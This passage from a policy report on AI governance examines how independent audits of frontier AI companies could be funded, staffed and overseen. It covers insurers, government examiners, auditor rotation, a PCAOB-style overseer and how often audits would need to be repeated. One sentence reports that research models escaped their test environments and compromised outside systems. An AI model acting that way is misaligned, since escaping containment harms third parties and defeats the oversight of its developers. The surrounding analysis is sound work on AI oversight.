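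The CSIS proposal also puts verification before insurance. It describes the market's worst failure as insurers' inability to see which models a client runs, how the client governs them or whether its controls exist, and argues that solving this through verification would make the other failures easier to repair. A supporter of the FRONTIER Act in Fortune (2026) similarly expects compulsory verification to attract talent to the field and make insurance possible. If they are right, insurers could eventually be good customers for audits of frontier AI companies, but someone else has to pay for the first ones. Insurance also looks better suited to frequent, moderate losses than to the theft of a dangerous model.

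### Government examiners

A government agency could employ the auditors itself. It would decide whom to send, as an aviation regulator does, and could use its own powers after a bad report. Stein and colleagues recommend funding this with a mix of public money and industry fees. In the American industries they compared, public bodies did more of the auditing where a few large companies dominated the market. A few large companies also dominate frontier AI, which would keep the number of audits manageable.

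The staff would be harder to find. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI, as nuclear safety does. Their estimate is rough, and it includes people who design audits and review the work of private firms. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. The British institute has recruited over 100 technical staff, but an American agency that tried to hire twice as many would have to compete with the country's AI companies and with the evaluators it was meant to help.

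Government examiners would not depend on the companies for income, but they would depend on politicians. In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering a working group of officials and industry executives to design a system for vetting new models. One option would have given oversight to the National Security Agency and two other security offices, and a review would not necessarily have stopped a release. Hatheway objects that companies should not help design their own examination. She also notes that American policy aims at "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" in AI. An administration with that aim may be reluctant to publish a serious fault in the country's best model.

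Security agencies are well equipped to protect information about where model weights are stored. They are also used to keeping their conclusions secret, so insurers, customers and the public might learn less from a government audit than from one by METR. An agency could reduce this problem by publishing an opinion on each claim and classifying only the evidence.

### Rotation and joint audits

If companies keep choosing and paying their auditors, mandatory rotation would at least limit what an auditor could gain by keeping a client. Koivula and Tlaie propose rotating assessors after a set period, as Britain requires listed companies to do with their auditors. Studies of financial audits suggest that audits get worse for the first few years after a change of firm. AI companies may also have no other auditor to switch to.

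For Anthropic, the plausible candidates are the six organisations already working with it or with OpenAI. Anthropic owns part of Goodfire and has a joint business with Accenture, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks. That leaves METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. If they could each serve only once, Anthropic would run out of auditors after three years with one-year terms, or after 30 years with the ten-year terms that Europe allows. OpenAI signed up METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire at once, so a rule that replaced all four after their pilots would leave it with almost no candidates.

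In a joint audit, two auditors examine the same company and both sign the report. France has long required this for companies that publish consolidated accounts. A joint audit makes a company's threat to dismiss one auditor less effective, because the other stays and knows what the first one found. The AI Evaluator Forum letter calls for several embedded organisations, which is similar, but in a true joint audit both auditors must examine the same claim. The table shows how many times a company could change auditors before it had to rehire a previous one.

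| Auditors able to do the work | One auditor at a time | Two jointly, both replaced together | Two jointly, replaced one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Joint audits also need more people. If the second auditor repeated a quarter of the work at each of the eight companies, the programme would grow from 64 full-time people to 80, or about 107 after allowing for holidays, training and gaps. Rotation also spreads secrets, because after two rounds each of three auditors could know the defences of every company in the industry.

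If auditors could return after sitting out one term, rotation would not run out of auditors, since two could alternate indefinitely. But rotation would then do less to protect independence, because an auditor hoping to return has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Even with a new lead auditor, the person who does the hardest part of the audit might not change. There are perhaps ten cluster specialists in the world, and the new lead auditor would probably hire the same one as the old. A rotation rule would therefore have to let these specialists stay longer than lead auditors.

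Rotation matters less if a public body assigns the auditor, because the auditor then does not need to keep the company as a client. Rotation would still help prevent auditors from becoming too familiar with the company, and a change every five years or so would probably be enough for that.

### How the options compare

A compulsory levy with public assignment deals best with the auditor's dependence on the company. It costs the companies little and uses existing auditors, but it requires a law that also guarantees access, because even an auditor with a secure fee learns nothing if the company can refuse access. A pooled fund could start sooner and serve as a trial, and legislators could later make contributions compulsory. The ratings below are judgements based on the arguments above, because nobody has tried most of these options on AI companies.

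| Option | Dependence | Demand for experts | Confidentiality | Need for new law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company chooses and pays, as now | High | Moderate | Company controls who learns its secrets | None |
| Voluntary pooled fund | Medium; companies can leave or refuse access | Moderate | Company must trust an auditor it did not choose | None |
| Compulsory levy, public assignment | Low on companies; some on the government | Moderate, plus a small staff to assign auditors | As for the pooled fund, and a public body also holds reports | Yes, for the levy and for access |
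| Competing licensed verifiers | High, unless the state assigns them | High; each verifier needs its own specialists | Companies may show secrets to several verifiers while shopping | Yes, for licences |
| Liability insurers | Medium; low for small losses, higher beyond the policy limit | High; auditors and risk modellers | Insurers also need sensitive details to set a price | Yes, if cover is compulsory |
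| Government examiners | Low on companies; high on the government | Very high; possibly hundreds of staff | Strong protection against leaks, but findings may stay secret | Yes, for compulsory access |
| Rotation or joint audits, added to any of these | Lower than without them | Higher | Weaker; more outsiders learn the secrets | Only if compulsory |

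## Who should check the auditors?

Readers learn little from a clean audit report unless somebody finds and punishes bad audits. Suppose 70% of the claims AI companies make about their internal access controls are true, and a careful auditor approves every true claim and one false claim in five. If every auditor is careful, a clean report raises the chance that the claim is true from 70% to 92%. If half the auditors approve everything, a clean report raises it only to 80%. If they all do, it stays at 70%. Readers can't tell which case applies, because a careless auditor's report can use the same words as a careful one's.

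Most bad audits are discovered only after something else has gone wrong. The company has no reason to complain about a clean report, and outsiders can't see the evidence behind it. If an auditor skips the work at a company whose controls happen to be sound, probably nobody will find out. Investors learned how Andersen had audited Enron because Enron went bankrupt.

In AI, even failures may stay hidden. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credits the companies for reporting this but argues that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

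### A PCAOB for AI

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would write auditing standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work and publish what it learned about the market. It could fine an auditor, withdraw its accreditation or refer a serious case for enforcement. A government would give final approval to the standards, which would make them legitimate. The body itself would be private, so it could pay staff more than a government agency can.

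The standards would set the goals of an audit and leave the methods open to revision. Rigid rules encourage box-ticking and soon go out of date, while loose ones let companies look for an auditor who will give a favorable opinion. For access controls, the standard might require auditors to account for every usable copy of a model, without specifying which logs to read.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe how the inspections could work. The overseer would review some audits at random, along with those where a mistake would do the most harm and those that had drawn credible complaints. It would accept each audit, accept it with corrections or call it materially deficient. An auditor whose conclusions were unsupported would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and one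 with serious or repeated faults would get no new work while the overseer reviewed its approval. Each approval would cover only certain kinds of work, so an auditor approved to assess classroom software could not use that approval to assess the security of model weights.

Kalkar and colleagues don't want the overseer to evaluate AI systems itself, because that would give it a conflict of interest. Another approved auditor would do any repeat work and be paid from a reserve that neither the companies nor the original auditor could block. Two of the paper's four authors work at Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company that such a body might oversee, yet they want the overseer to have strong powers.

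An overseer can be captured too. The government that creates it may later want less aggressive inspectors, as happened when the SEC replaced almost the whole board of the PCAOB. Brundage and colleagues propose letting several governments appoint and remove board members, and funding the overseer from several sources. That would make it harder for one government to replace the board, but Congress is very unlikely to let foreign appointees fine American firms.

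Ho, a former PCAOB board member, wants to go in the opposite direction. According to Thomson Reuters' *Former PCAOB board member calls for sweeping reforms to audit regulator*, she would fold the PCAOB into the SEC within three years, so that Congress controlled its budget and the usual rules for federal agencies applied to it. Her plan would make the overseer more accountable, but it would also make it easier for Congress to cut the overseer's funding.

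To limit capture by industry, Brundage and colleagues ask for "significant representation" on the board from outside both AI and auditing. The PCAOB's rule is stronger because it keeps accountants in a minority. A majority from outside both industries would be safer, since industry members could outvote a minority of outsiders. Outsiders would know less about computing clusters, but staff could supply that knowledge.

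An overseer's early funding also matters. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reports that Brundage's institute, AVERI, which promotes these ideas and does not plan to audit anyone, has taken money from Fathom, the AI Underwriting Company and some current and former employees of frontier AI companies. An overseer that started with the same donors would have ties to several groups with an interest in its rules.

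An overseer would find it harder to hire staff than to raise money. AVERI wanted $13 million to employ 14 people for two years, so an overseer of the same size would cost about $6.5 million a year, a tenth of what the 0.1% levy on Anthropic and OpenAI would raise. But if only about ten people outside the companies can review a large training cluster, each one the overseer hires leaves one fewer to do the audits. It could borrow specialists for a few weeks at a time, as long as they did not review their own employer's work or audits of companies they had recently left.

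American law has only pieces of this so far. California's AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that the governor's expert group was to advise on whether the state should define an adequate audit. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, study the assessors' capacity and independence every year, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X. Such a study could reveal a shortage of assessors but would not detect a bad audit.

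### How many audits to repeat

Brundage and colleagues suggest inspecting audits by re-performance, in which a separate auditor gets the same access as the first and repeats the audit. Whether this deters careless auditors depends on how often it happens.

Suppose the overseer re-performs 10% of audits, chosen at random, and re-performance exposes a bad audit half the time. Each bad audit then has a 5% chance of exposure. An auditor who does five bad audits a year goes undetected with probability:

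0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77 after one year

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46 after three years

On average, the auditor would do 20 bad audits over four years before the overseer caught one. This is tolerable in financial auditing because there are thousands of audits a year, so even a small sample gives inspectors hundreds of files to learn from. The programme estimated earlier for frontier AI has only 32 audits a year, four at each of eight companies. A 10% sample would be about three audits, and an auditor might do one bad audit a year instead of five.

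| Share of audits re-performed | Five bad audits a year: undetected after one year / three years | One bad audit a year: undetected after one year / three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.77 / 0.46 | 0.95 / 0.86 |
| 25% | 0.51 / 0.13 | 0.88 / 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.24 / 0.01 | 0.75 / 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.03 / below 0.01 | 0.50 / 0.13 |

The overseer would have to repeat about 83% of all audits to have an 80% chance of catching the second auditor within three years. If a repeat took as much work as the original, doing this would require 53 full-time people in addition to the 64 doing the audits, and the field doesn't have them.

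Smaller penalties would work, though, if the overseer repeated more audits. If it repeated every audit and caught half the false ones, the $61 million penalty in the earlier example could fall to about $6 million.

A cheaper method is to repeat a random quarter of every audit, which would take about 16 people. This works well against an auditor who does poor work throughout. If the poor work is confined to one part, the overseer has only a one-in-four chance of repeating that part, no better than if it had repeated a quarter of the audits in full. It would do better to repeat the same few essential checks every time, such as whether the list of model copies is complete and who can use the emergency accounts. There would also be no secret inspection list for an audit firm to obtain, as KPMG obtained the PCAOB's.

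Re-performance can also wrongly fault good audits. Suppose 10% of the 32 audits are bad and the second auditor wrongly faults 5% of the good ones. If the overseer repeats them all, it will expose about 1.6 bad audits a year and wrongly fault about 1.4 good ones. Nearly half its adverse findings would be mistakes, so it should not punish an auditor because of a single finding. Kalkar and colleagues would send disputed findings to a panel of auditors who had no part in the original work, an idea they take from Britain's financial regulator.

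Each repeat audit exposes the company's secrets to another team. New technology could reduce that problem for tests of models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot that runs tests in cryptographically secure environments. Brundage and colleagues describe similar experiments in which an evaluator and a company each kept their material private. Those experiments used a small language model, and the methods need to become much more efficient before they suit frontier models. These methods would not help a second auditor of access controls, who would still have to interview the engineers.

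### Access and evidence

An overseer also has to judge whether the auditor's evidence supports the conclusion, because an embedded team could spend six months inside a company and still write a report that proves very little. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make the results useful now that AI companies have promised outsiders access to their operations.

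In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) proposes two questions from her training as a biologist: what did the researchers measure, and which claims does that support? She gives the example of a paper claiming that a treatment suppresses production of a protein. The researchers measured how much of the protein the cells contained, which could also fall because the cells break it down faster.

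The same gap exists in an audit of access controls. An auditor who reads the permissions system and finds that nobody has the right to copy a model has checked one system on one day, but the claim being audited covers much more. Brundage and colleagues point out that someone could carry model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, so the hardest part is showing that the evidence is complete.

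An overseer could require auditors to link each conclusion to its evidence and to write down their planned tests beforehand, so that they can't choose convenient tests later. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be an acceptable result. Otherwise a company gains by withholding records, because an auditor with nothing to criticise may feel obliged to approve.

Some audits are also easier to oversee than others. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that evaluations are getting less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. Where no reliable method exists, an overseer can hardly punish an auditor for failing to follow one. Security specialists already know how to test permissions, so the overseer could enforce strict standards for those tests first.

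### Signals that need no second audit

Since the overseer can't repeat everything, it needs cheaper signs of where to look.

Disagreements between evaluators studying the same question are informative because at least one evaluator must be wrong or have seen different evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Agreement is weaker evidence that evaluators are right in such a close-knit field, and Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that AI evaluation could become an ideological "monoculture".

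An overseer can also check how often an auditor reports adverse findings. If one audit in five deserves an adverse finding, a careful auditor still has a 17% chance of finding none in eight audits, so eight clean reports don't prove that an auditor is careless. The chance falls below 5% only after 14 audits. Most AI auditors would take years to complete that many, and once they knew the overseer was counting, they could add trivial criticisms to raise their rate.

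Signed reports let readers trace an auditor's record. American audit firms must name the partner who led each audit of a listed company on Form AP, and in many audits they must also describe the hardest judgements, known as critical audit matters. George Botic, then acting chair of the PCAOB, listed both among the protections investors would lose without it (CFO Brew, *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB*, 2025). The AI overseer could publish a register of who signed each audit report, including their past employers, shareholdings in AI companies and family ties to them. A register costs little and would let journalists and rivals find conflicts that the overseer had missed.

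The strongest signal of a poor audit is an incident in an area the auditor had approved. If someone steals a model a month after a clean report on access controls, the overseer should review the auditor's file. The company might have broken the control after the auditor left, so the file has to show what the auditor checked and when. There will be few such incidents, and the overseer will hear of them only if companies have to report them.

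Overseers could plant faults to test auditors rather than wait for a disaster to reveal a bad audit. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding simulated cases in evaluators' ordinary work, a form of proficiency testing they take from forensic science. An overseer could arrange for a company to create an account that can copy a dummy model, then see whether the auditor finds the account. Only a few people at the company should know about the test, because anyone who knows could tip off an auditor they like.

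The overseer could also track how companies respond to the faults auditors report. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) counted 1,120 findings about frontier models in 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response linked to the finding. The share that companies ignored is probably lower, because they may have fixed some faults without saying so.

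Governments did little more. The study found that 40 of 211 adverse findings had some documented effect on policy, and only one case involved binding action. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Careful audits would be more useful if an overseer published a list of the faults each company had not fixed.

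### Liability and protection

Liability gives auditors a reason to avoid mistakes, but the possible damage in AI is far larger than their fees. If a court made the auditor who approved the access controls pay 1% of the damage from the $100 billion theft in the insurance example, the auditor would owe $1 billion. At the same 0.1% chance a year, the expected cost would be $1 million a year, more than the estimated price of an audit at the lowest assurance level.

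Brundage and colleagues expect auditors in this position to turn down the riskiest systems, which most need an outside check. They also worry that a company could sue an auditor over an honest report that hurt its share price. They propose a safe harbour that would legally protect auditors who act in good faith, follow established good practice and handle sensitive information responsibly. They warn against drafting it so broadly that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable when something goes wrong. AI companies could offer part of this protection now by promising in their contracts not to retaliate.

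If auditors wrote the standard they must meet to be protected from lawsuits, they could make it lenient and become immune from most suits. The overseer should therefore set the standard, and an auditor who wants the protection should have to produce working papers that show it did the work.

A reasonable compromise would be to cap damages for auditors who were careless but honest, with no cap for fraud. The fewer bad audits the overseer catches, the higher the cap would have to be.

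Employees can expose a bad audit faster than any inspector because they know about problems such as a shared password or a forgotten server. They also have the most to lose. After OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three employees, one of them wrote that former colleagues feared their personal phones would be searched for messages to outsiders, CNBC reported.

A law could protect employees who tell an accredited auditor or the overseer something relevant to a claim under audit. The auditor would be bound to secrecy, so the company's information would stay inside the audit, and the company could still discipline anyone who leaked it to the public. Employees would be safer going to the overseer, who could ask the auditor to check several areas to hide the source of the tip. The company might still guess the source if the team had only three engineers.

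Brundage and colleagues also suggest paying bounties to whistleblowers who report that a company has deceived its auditors or left out something important. A bounty would have to be large to tempt an employee whose shares are worth millions, but large bounties might encourage people to delay reporting a small problem until it became serious enough to earn one.

### What a company's own auditors can add

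Internal auditors examine a company's controls and report to its board instead of to the managers whose work they examine. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) favour a chief audit executive on the company's staff who brings in outside specialists as needed. They judge that access controls change more slowly than models and that ordinary IT auditors can transfer their skills to checking those controls.

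Internal audit would therefore put little strain on the supply of AI specialists. It would also cover the time between outside audits. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a yearly outside audit could leave three releases unexamined. Internal auditors can also see things that outsiders often can't, such as model architecture and staff messages, although the company should still limit what each auditor sees.

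The limits of internal auditing are familiar from other industries. *Independent Evaluations*, part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, acknowledges that outside scrutiny may make a company less frank with itself, but warns that organisations tend to forgive their own faults. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) notes that internal auditors may investigate any process in a company, yet most industries also use external auditors. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), internal audits are effective only if the company is willing to act on them. Internal auditors at an AI company would probably also own shares in it.

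If a board hired one firm for both the internal and external audits, as Enron did with Andersen, the internal audit files would no longer be a separate record.

Those files, if kept separate, could help the overseer catch a bad outside audit. If the internal auditors reported in March that four people shared an administrator password, and the outside auditor gave the access controls a clean report in April without mentioning it, the overseer would have a strong lead without repeating any work. A law could require companies to keep internal audit reports and show them to the overseer on request. Internal auditors might write less down as a result, so the overseer would have to keep the files confidential and use them to judge the outside auditor, not to penalize the company for each fault it records.
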